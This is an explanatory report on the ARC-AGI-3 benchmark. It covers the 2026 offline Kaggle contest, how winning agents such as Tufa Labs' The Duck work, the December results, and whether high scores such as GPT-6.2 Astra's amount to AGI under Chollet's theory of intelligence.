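|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | $700,000 | the first eligible agent to score 100% |
| Top scores | $75,000 | the first five places ($40,000, $15,000, $10,000, $5,000 and $5,000) |
| June milestone | $37,500 | the three best open-source entries by 30 June ($25,000, $10,000 and $2,500) |
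| September milestone | $37,500 | the three best by 30 September (the same amounts) |

The Foundation guaranteed the $150,000 in smaller prizes. The $700,000 grand prize requires a score of 100% and carries over to the next annual contest if nobody wins it. A team that finishes first with 99% gets $40,000.

The contest opened on 25 March 2026, the day the benchmark launched. Programs were due on 2 November and papers on 8 November, and the Foundation announced the results on 4 December.

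### Why a company's 100% does not win

Competitors submit their code to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden games. The program has no internet access while it plays. This rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which run on their companies' servers.

Competitors must also release, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, all the code and methods they wrote. Anything they took from others must be open source too. They have to publish before they receive their official score, so they cannot wait to see whether they have won.

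GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score meets none of these conditions. The Foundation tested the model through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI has not released it for others to run. Companies can enter, and a team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest. But to claim the $700,000, OpenAI would have to publish a system that reaches 100% offline on the contest's hardware.

That hardware is modest. Jeroen Cottaar, a member of the team that won the ARC-AGI-3 track, said in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) that a program has nine hours to play 110 games on a single RTX 6000, an Nvidia graphics card. By comparison, ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on 55 games with the Standard harness.

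The figure of 110 equals the combined size of the semi-private and fully private sets. Kaggle probably runs both, as it does for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes 240 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2's two hidden sets.

A program that plays the 110 games one after another in nine hours has less than five minutes per game on average. People in the Foundation's tests had about 20 minutes. Cottaar's team said its agent could take an hour to solve a single level, so a program has to play many games at once on the same card.

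Cottaar considered a score of 100% "essentially impossible", since one wrong theory on one level would rule it out. That is slightly too strict, because very efficient play on other levels of the same game can make up for a weak one, though it cannot make up for a bad result in another game. If the games are independent, an agent with a 99% chance of a perfect score on each game has a 58% chance of a perfect score on all 55 games in one hidden set. With a 95% chance per game, that falls to 6%.

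### The preview contest of 2025

The Foundation had tried out the format a year earlier with a smaller contest. It ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025, according to ARC Prize, in partnership with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The rules mentioned two hidden games, but the Foundation used three. It received 12 submissions and tested eight of them on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results, including these four:

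| Agent | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | learns which actions change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | maps visited states and learns to rank moves | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | maps visited states | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | combines a language model with a small special-purpose programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |

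Blind Squirrel took second place although Fluxonian had a higher score. The Foundation evidently ranked the entries by the number of levels they completed.

Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a small AI research laboratory, built StochasticGoose in two weeks. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes its design. The core is a convolutional neural network, a type of network that looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. It receives the current screen and estimates how likely each of the five keys, and a click on each of the 4,096 cells, is to change it. The program then repeats these steps:

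1. It chooses an action at random, favouring those that the network expects to change the screen. It first decides between a key and a click, and for a click it then picks the cell.
2. It plays the action and records whether the screen changed.
3. It trains the network on these records, leaving out duplicates.
4. When it reaches a new level, it deletes the records and starts again with an untrained network.

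In vc33, the game with the switches and containers, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned what it could click on. Because the network detects the same patterns anywhere on the screen, what it learns from one switch also applies to similar switches elsewhere.

The program does not infer the goal. It completes a level when it happens to reach the winning state, and the network only helps it avoid useless moves. It finished two of the three hidden games this way, but used about 14,000 actions per completed level, so it scored only 12.58%.

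A reinforcement learning program usually learns from rewards by trying the same task many times. In these games the only clear reward is completing a level, and the player never returns to that level to improve on its first attempt. Smit's more ambitious idea was therefore to reward the program for exploring situations where it could not yet predict the next screen. He could not get this to work in time, so he treated any change on the screen as worth exploring.

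Will Dick's Blind Squirrel used the levels it completed to guide its later play. It built a graph of the states it had visited and removed moves that changed nothing or led back in a circle. After completing a level, it worked backwards through the graph and labelled each state with its distance from the end. If it went from state A to B to C and then finished the level, C was one move away, B two and A three. It trained a small image-recognition network on these labels to rank its possible moves, then used the rankings on the next level.

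This helps if progress on the next level resembles progress on the last one, but ARC-AGI-3 games often add a new rule at each level, which makes the old rankings less reliable.

The Foundation concluded that some preview games were too easy to beat by random search. Smit told Machine Learning Street Talk that the Foundation had "hardened" the new games against his method. In the preview, a useless click did not move the bar showing how many moves are left. In the 2026 games it does, so almost any action changes the screen and the network has little to learn from. The penalty for wasted actions made the method even less useful. Smit said he had only wanted to see how high he could score in two weeks and did not think Chollet would consider his method a good solution.

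Fluxonian completed few levels, but it used about 2,400 actions for each one, a sixth as many as StochasticGoose.

### The entries that won in June

By the first milestone of the 2026 contest, the leading teams had switched to language models. According to ARC Prize, the three winners all ran open models with about 30 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Tufa Labs came first with an agent called The Duck, Reki came second, and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad came third with "forge".

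Reki's agent sends labelled pictures of the most recent screens to Google's Gemma 4 model. The model replies with a description of what changed, a short plan and the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it also updates its notes on what it has learned. The software corrects badly formatted replies and rejects moves that the game does not allow.

Reki also wrote rules for choosing where to click. When the agent needs to explore or the model fails to give a usable move, the agent favours small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. If clicking on one type of object never has any effect, the agent stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. The software contains no solutions to any game, but these rules come from a person's idea of what games usually look like.

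Murad's "forge" uses the same model and a similar method. It can also generate several candidate moves, use a separate component to choose between them, and restrict itself to safe moves when the model's confidence is low. His best-scoring run had all these extra features turned off.

Tufa Labs similarly found that its hand-designed tools made The Duck play worse, and that the model did better when it could improvise. The team attributed its progress mainly to better models and to showing the model pictures as well as numbers. Two results are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that these entries did not succeed because of extra tooling.

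After the June winners were published, ARC Prize encouraged newcomers to copy one of them or an official template and build on it. Reki and Murad had both started from the same template. The November entries were therefore not independent attempts, and some may share much of their code. The second milestone closed on 30 September.

### How The Duck plays

The Duck treats a game as a programming problem. In June it used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in a version that stores each parameter in one byte. The parameters take up about 27 gigabytes, little enough for a single professional graphics card. ARC Prize and Smit describe how it works:

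1. The software puts the state of the game into variables in a live Python session, where the model can run code and see the result immediately.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture or as a grid of characters, or uses a tool that divides the screen into regions and lets it zoom in. It chooses whichever view is most useful at the time.
3. It reasons in words about what the objects are, how they behave and what the goal might be.
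4. It writes and runs code to test an idea or plan a route. It might write a simplified copy of the game and search it for the shortest winning sequence of moves.
5. It plays one or more actions in the real game, looks at the result and returns to step 2.
6. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions and the recent history.

The last step resembles how the official harness handles long games, which OpenAI blamed for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The Duck can reduce the damage because its Python session keeps variables after the messages that created them are gone, so a model can still use a rule or a map it stored there.

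Smit told Machine Learning Street Talk that the team preferred code to a network that directly predicts the next action because such a network spends the same amount of computation on every move. In a maze, a player does most of the thinking at the start and can then make a series of moves without much further thought. A program can plan the route once and then follow it.

The idea came partly from research on harnesses for commercial models. Smit said he was inspired by Symbolica's harness and by RGB-Agent, a system published by Alexis Fox. Both had done well on the public games with Anthropic's Opus models. Tufa Labs had to make the approach work with a much smaller model on games that nobody outside the Foundation had seen.

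The agent often failed because it chose the wrong goal. Stefano Viel, another team member, said that it could complete many levels if its first theory was right, but that after two wrong theories it was very hard to get it out of the loop. It might decide that the goal was to use up the energy bar, or to step ten times in the same area. In ls20, versions of the agent sometimes matched the shapes and reached the exit but stopped one move too early because they inferred that the last step led outside the maze.

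The team saw the same weakness in the AI tools it used. When it asked a coding agent to raise the score automatically, the agent made tiny adjustments to settings and missed larger problems. The improvements came from people who read the game logs and fixed faults one at a time.

Tufa Labs was also training models for this type of game. Smit said the team had made many games of its own in addition to the 25 public ones. Its training rewarded a model for completing levels with few actions and for writing code that ran. It also took the length of the model's reasoning into account, because an agent that thinks too long about each step runs out of time. The main difficulty was that a game can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the team trained on shorter stretches and hoped the skill would carry over to whole games.

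These are the team's own explanations, given in a friendly interview. The podcast, also known as MLST, discloses that Tufa Labs sponsors it. The team had four months after the June deadline to change its agent, so the version that won in November may have worked differently.

### The results of December 2026

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. Faisal reports that nobody scored 100%, so the $700,000 remains unclaimed. Under the published prize schedule, Tufa Labs earned $40,000 for first place, in addition to its $25,000 from June.

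Cottaar said in the summer that 90% seemed possible within the contest's limits. The winning score was well below that, but still high for an agent that runs offline on one graphics card. The best open-weight model in the Foundation's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 5.8% with the Standard harness. Even GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% with the same harness.

These comparisons do not show that Tufa Labs has a better model than OpenAI. The Tufa Labs agent can write and run code, which the Standard harness does not allow, and the team had several months to prepare it for these games. The scores may also come from different sets of hidden games.

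The harness experiments left open whether a model that writes its own code can also do well on hidden games. If the final version of The Duck still worked as it did in June, its score of 72.56% is good evidence that such a model can. The score cannot show how much of the success came from writing code and how much from training on similar games.

The grand prize in the ARC-AGI-2 track required a score of 85%, which nobody had reached in 2024 or 2025. Chen won it by scoring 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls it the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Three other teams passed 85%, and the four shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Fox and colleagues won first place in the paper track for their searchable game log.

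Faisal puts the total awarded at nearly $1 million, of which Chen received about $450,000 for his scores and his paper. With the unclaimed $700,000, that accounts for about $1.7 million of the announced $2 million. Faisal does not say what happened to the rest.

The two Kaggle competitions drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. For 2025, when there was only one competition, Chollet and colleagues counted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The number of papers rose from 90 in 2025 to 708. Faisal dates the 90 papers to 2024, but Chollet and colleagues show that they were from 2025 and that there were 47 in 2024.

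### What a contest adds to tests of commercial models

The contest protects the hidden games from leaks better than a test on a company's servers does, because competitors send in their code and never receive the games.

The competition also fixes the amount of computing power available during play, so teams cannot raise their scores by paying for more computation, the way OpenAI did with its o3 preview in 2024. However, the nine-hour limit covers only the games. A team with access to a large data centre can still spend far more than its rivals on training beforehand.

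The open-source rule lets outsiders find out why an entry works. Reki built an agent whose features can be switched on and off one at a time, so anyone can measure what each contributes. Tufa Labs describes training on games it made itself. Outsiders can't examine a company's model in this way. Researchers suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on games like these, but they cannot check.

Other teams can also reuse published work. Case and Danger wrote a program for ARC-AGI-2 that contains no neural network and searches for short rules that explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. It needed less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles, which left enough time to also run the previous year's winning program. Together, the two programs scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

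Contest scores also have weaknesses, because teams spend months adapting their programs to a single game format. The contest allows both Reki's rules about buttons and Tufa Labs' home-made games, which may help a system on the hidden games without making it better at anything else. The Foundation objects to this kind of preparation when it tests commercial models but rewards it in the contest.

Teams can also adapt to the hidden games without seeing them, by keeping the changes that raise their score on the live leaderboard. They submitted about 12 entries each on average. Murad noted that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores, which gives teams a good reason to rely on the leaderboard instead. If the final ranking uses a separate set of games, as the two hidden sets suggest, some of the gains from this trial and error will disappear. With thousands of teams,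 the best entry is still likely to have had some luck.

The contest's limits also make a low score hard to interpret. An agent may fail because its method is poor, its model is too small or it runs out of time. Running the published code for longer, or with a larger model, could show which of these was the cause. The team can run these tests on the public games, but only the Foundation can run them on the hidden ones.

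## Whether beating the benchmark would mean AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 among the model's achievements. The same day, ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Its reasons go back to a theory of intelligence that François Chollet published in 2019.

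### Intelligence as efficient learning

AI researchers have usually judged a system by its skill at a task such as chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected that developers can produce skill without intelligence, by programming the solution or by training the system on enough examples. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares using a skill to driving on existing roads, and intelligence to building roads to places that have none.

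Chollet's paper turns this idea into a formula. In simplified form:

```
intelligence = average over many tasks of

     skill reached × generalisation difficulty
     -----------------------------------------
               priors + experience
```

- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test situations differ from those the system practised on.
- **Priors** are what the system knew about the task before it started.
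- **Experience** is the relevant information it then got from practice.

The full formula also weights tasks by their importance and averages over the different ways a system could practise. Chollet defines its quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs, and no general method can calculate those lengths, so researchers can use the formula to design tests but not to compute a score.

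Suppose two systems become equally good at the same unfamiliar game, and both started with one unit of relevant knowledge. System A needed one unit of experience and system B needed four. The formula divides A's result by 2 and B's by 5, so it rates A as two and a half times as intelligent on this task. But if A's developers had trained it on very similar games, it might have started with four units of knowledge. The formula would then divide both results by 5, and A's advantage would disappear.

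The Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In April 2026, ARC Prize called people "our only proof point of general intelligence".

ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of this definition. It uses the number of actions taken as a proxy for experience. The Foundation tries to control priors and generalisation difficulty, rather than measure them, by basing the games on Core Knowledge and making the hidden games different from the public ones. "Any skill" is the hardest part of the definition to test, because 110 hidden games cover very little of what people can learn.

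### What a gap proves and what closing it proves

The ARC Prize Foundation has used the benchmark's scores to argue that AGI has not arrived. When it released its recordings of human players in April, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The argument is that an AGI could learn whatever people can learn, people can learn these games, and the models could not. If the test was fair, one clear failure of this kind is enough to show that a model is not an AGI.

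Beating the benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI, because the system could learn these games as efficiently as people and still be unable to learn something else that people find easy.

In his December 2024 report on OpenAI's o3, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to achieving AGI. He said AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, beating one benchmark is not enough if people can still create other tasks of this kind. ARC Prize says it also warned people at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI."

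A score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how close a model is to human level on one kind of task. The Foundation has not always made this clear. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. Someone who watched the best score rise from below 1% to 100% could reasonably conclude that models had reached that level.

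A high score is still some evidence of AGI, and its strength depends on how likely a system short of AGI is to pass. If an AGI would almost certainly pass, and a system short of AGI would pass with probability p, then a pass multiplies the odds of AGI by about 1/p. Someone who initially gave the system a 10% chance of being AGI should raise that to 18% if they think p is one half, or to 53% if they think it is one tenth.

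The disagreement is therefore largely about how easily a system that is not an AGI could beat the games. That depends on whether general intelligence is efficient learning, whether the games measure efficient learning, whether action counts compare people and AI fairly, and whether the models had not been prepared for the games.

### Whether general intelligence is efficient learning

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition does not depend on how a system acquired its skills, so a model that needed a million practice examples for every job would still qualify if it then did most jobs better than people.

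ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a system meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that Astra's results in the games leave open whether it meets that definition. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks.

The Foundation replies that a system with skill but without efficient learning depends on people. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field once someone has assembled the data and a way to check answers. This work is expensive and has to be repeated for each new field. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need it.

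This is a good reason to care about learning efficiency, even for someone who only cares about the economy, but it does not show that the term AGI should be reserved for systems that learn efficiently. If companies keep paying to extend a system to one field after another, it could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting the Foundation's. Much of the public argument about whether AGI has arrived is between people who use the term in these two ways.

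### Whether the games measure it

In May 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-3 as the "lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation" and said that real-world tasks make the same demands.

OpenAI objected that low scores partly reflected the test setup, and the ARC Prize Foundation responded in September by adding the Provider Adapter harness. But it still holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, relying only on its own notes.

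By that condition, there is still a gap and no current model is an AGI, because the best score with the Standard harness is 81.2%. The Foundation does not seem to have drawn this conclusion itself. The condition is debatable, though. A person who lost their train of thought after every move and had to rely on notes would also play worse, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The remaining 18.8-point gap is much weaker evidence against AGI than the launch scores were.

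Critics of the high scores worry that the games are too simple. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called Astra's success impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He suspected that the model does best where answers can be checked, and he thought the key question was how robustly it can build world models.

The ARC Prize Foundation largely agrees. In September, it wrote that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", are deterministic, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

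The games are also short. The median successful human attempt took about eight minutes, whereas people need months or years to learn a language or a trade. A system could be excellent at learning within eight minutes but unable to keep building on what it learned over a year. The Foundation's definition of AGI covers both abilities, but the games test only learning over short periods.

Describing the games as a lowest common denominator supports the claim that failure matters, because a system that cannot cope with novelty in a small, clean game will probably struggle in a messy office too. The description gives no reason to think that a system that passes is AGI.

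### Whether action counts allow a fair comparison

ARC Prize concluded from Astra's low action counts that, by its measure of action efficiency, the model had matched and surpassed people.

Counting other resources might lead to a different conclusion. ARC Prize estimated what a tester's brain costs to run. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a session of an hour and a half takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of about nine games. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, roughly 500,000 times as much. This exaggerates the difference, because the price of an AI model also covers hardware, staff and profit, while the brain estimate covers only electricity. Even so, Astra clearly does not match a person's efficiency in every sense.

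ARC Prize replies that cost measures how much computation a system used, while the number of actions measures how much experience it needed. This fits Chollet's theory, whose formula also leaves out computing power. Someone who accepts that intelligence is about learning from little experience should not mark a system down for using a lot of computation.

A more serious problem is that the theory's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and the action count doesn't measure priors. A tester started with Core Knowledge and whatever else they had learned in life, perhaps including years of video games. Astra started with what it had learned from training that included far more text and code than anyone could read. Two players with the same action count can therefore differ greatly in how efficiently they learn.

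The Foundation answers that outside knowledge should be of little use in these games. The think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues partly supports this, since people and models compared the games with familiar things at about the same rate. But these comparisons show only the knowledge that a player mentions. General habits, such as ways of testing ideas or keeping track of positions, are also priors, and a company can train a model in them.

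### Whether the models came unprepared

A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because companies always beat such benchmarks by making large collections of similar games and training on them. The reader said that intelligence means facing what is completely new.

The Foundation shares the principle. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this kind of preparation "domain-specific overfitting" and says the leaderboard should discount it as far as possible. The benchmark is meant to measure what Chollet in 2019 called developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers.

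Strictly speaking, no frontier model on the leaderboard meets that standard. ARC Prize published three of the games in summer 2025, so even the developers of the launch models could have known the format. By the time OpenAI finished Astra, it could study 25 games and a paper on how the Foundation had designed them. The hidden games were still new to developers, but of a familiar type.

It is not known whether companies trained on lookalikes, and the evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. Astra's unchanged score on Artificial Analysis's general index suggests a narrow improvement. But Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra ranked clearly first among 268 models, with 169 points, on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. If that index is right, Astra improved at much more than puzzle games.

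Special preparation for the benchmark makes a high score weaker evidence that AGI has arrived, because a system with poor general abilities might pass after enough practice. A low score despite such practice is stronger evidence that AGI has not arrived than a low score without it.

Training on games might also teach a model something general, such as how to explore an unfamiliar situation. People get better at new games by playing old ones, and nobody considers that cheating. Researchers could check by testing the model on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, since a model that has learned to explore should do better on those too.

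### How the Foundation read the scores of autumn 2026

The Foundation's leaders emphasized different points in their reactions to Astra. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet brought forward his forecast for AGI. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement for OpenAI's launch announcement. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

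These statements are compatible. Kamradt's is about the benchmark, Knoop's about AGI, and Chollet's about how soon AGI will come. Kamradt's words were still useful to OpenAI, because readers can easily take "human parity" to mean more than a result on a set of games when it appears in an announcement accompanied by talk of an AGI era.

The Foundation said both before and after the result that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not change its definition of AGI.

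ARC Prize's view of what AI can do did change. In December 2025, it held that AGI would still need new ideas. The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* said that a key reason models fall short of AGI is their limited ability to deal with new fields. In September, ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar", meaning that it can build a model of an unfamiliar environment and achieve goals in it without instructions. The September statement is hard to reconcile with the April account unless companies had prepared their models for the games.

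OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, so it is unclear whether it contains the kind of new idea that the Foundation was waiting for. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, felt vindicated by the shorthand in Astra's notes, but complained that nobody outside OpenAI knows what produces the shorthand. Google and Anthropic had nearly caught up by mid-November, according to ARC Prize's results page, so whatever made the difference was not unique to one company.

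The Foundation also changed how it described the games. In May, while models were failing, it emphasised that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks. In September, after models had succeeded, it emphasised that the games do not represent the real world's complexity. Both can be true, since a simple game can require planning without resembling a job, but the Foundation would have been more convincing if it had given both points equal weight from the start.

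### The charge of moving goalposts

The argument soon spread beyond the Foundation. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recounts that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. The article criticizes both men. It says Marcus had helped develop a definition of AGI but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. It calls this moving of the goalposts the biggest mistake independent critics make.

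The same charge is easy to make against the Foundation. AI systems have now beaten three of its benchmarks, and each time the Foundation has said that AGI is still missing and built a harder test.

*ARC-AGI-3* defends the series by arguing that the tests were never the goal. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, which the paper calls "definitionally a moving target". Each benchmark covers the part of the gap that is most visible at the time.

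The timing supports the Foundation. Chollet published his criterion for AGI in December 2024. On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, Knoop described plans for a new version every year up to ARC-AGI-5, according to TBPN Digest. If the Foundation had expected to declare AGI at 100%, it would not have planned two successors while the best score was below 1%. It moved to a new test, as it had said it would, and kept the same definition of AGI.

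Under Chollet's criterion, AGI has arrived when people can no longer invent a suitable test, so no score on any test would lead the Foundation to say that it has arrived. The criterion is weak because someone may always find one more odd task that a machine fails, and a failure to find one might only mean that the test designers had run out of ideas. It needs some limit on how hard people search and how much a single odd task matters.

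One important limit is that the tasks must be easy for ordinary people, which stops the Foundation from demanding ever more exceptional abilities. ARC-AGI-4 may make this limit harder to keep.

### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it is about the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Case and Danger describe the theme as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said it was also exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

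The choice follows from how the Foundation interprets the past year. According to Faisal, it said in December that frontier AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its examples were OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude. The Foundation believes these results draw on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests (acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration) and that invention is still missing.

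The two are hard to distinguish. Mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a proof probably needed new ideas. The Foundation can reply that people posed the problem and that a human mathematician was involved. Still, it had written in its April paper that machines that produce paradigm-shifting innovation were well out of reach. It now needs a definition of invention that doesn't change every time an AI system does something new.

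The rule about ordinary people matters most for invention, because most people never make a scientific discovery. If ARC-AGI-4 required that kind of originality, most people would fail too, so a low AI score would not show that AI lacks an ability people generally have. The charge of moving the goalposts would then be fair, because the standard would have risen from a typical person to an exceptional one.

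The Foundation can avoid this by testing small inventions. Ordinary people constantly improvise, for example by using a chair as a ladder or making up a rule so that a younger child can join a game. If untrained testers can do the tasks in ARC-AGI-4 and the best models cannot, the result will support the Foundation's claim as the launch scores of ARC-AGI-3 did. The human tests will therefore matter at least as much as the AI scores.

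### Results on real work

Astra's lead is much smaller in tests that are closer to paid work. The Next Web reports that it scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, level with Claude Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 in comparable tests.

Artificial Analysis also found that Astra got better at some office work and worse at other kinds. Compared with its predecessor, its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by about 80 points on long knowledge-work projects and fell by about as much on a set of tasks weighted by their economic importance. Neither change is large, since a model rated 80 points higher than another should win about 61% of their comparisons.

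Results like these matter more for OpenAI's definition of AGI than for the Foundation's. An untrained person asked to produce an architect's drawings or an animated video would also fail for lack of practice, and that failure would not show that they learn slowly. To test how quickly a model learns, researchers would have to give it and a human beginner the same material on a trade that is new to both, and compare how much practice each needs.

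In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) also judged learning separately from work. The day after Astra's launch, he called the model "proto-AGI" because it had shown rapid learning but not open-ended invention or superiority at most paid work.

Many jobs also give less feedback than the games do. A player in ARC-AGI-3 soon sees on the screen that a prediction was wrong, but someone writing a research report gets no such correction along the way.

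If Marcus is right that models do best where they can check their answers, success in the games may not carry over to work where they cannot. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests whether a system notices, without feedback from the environment, that its work is not good enough.
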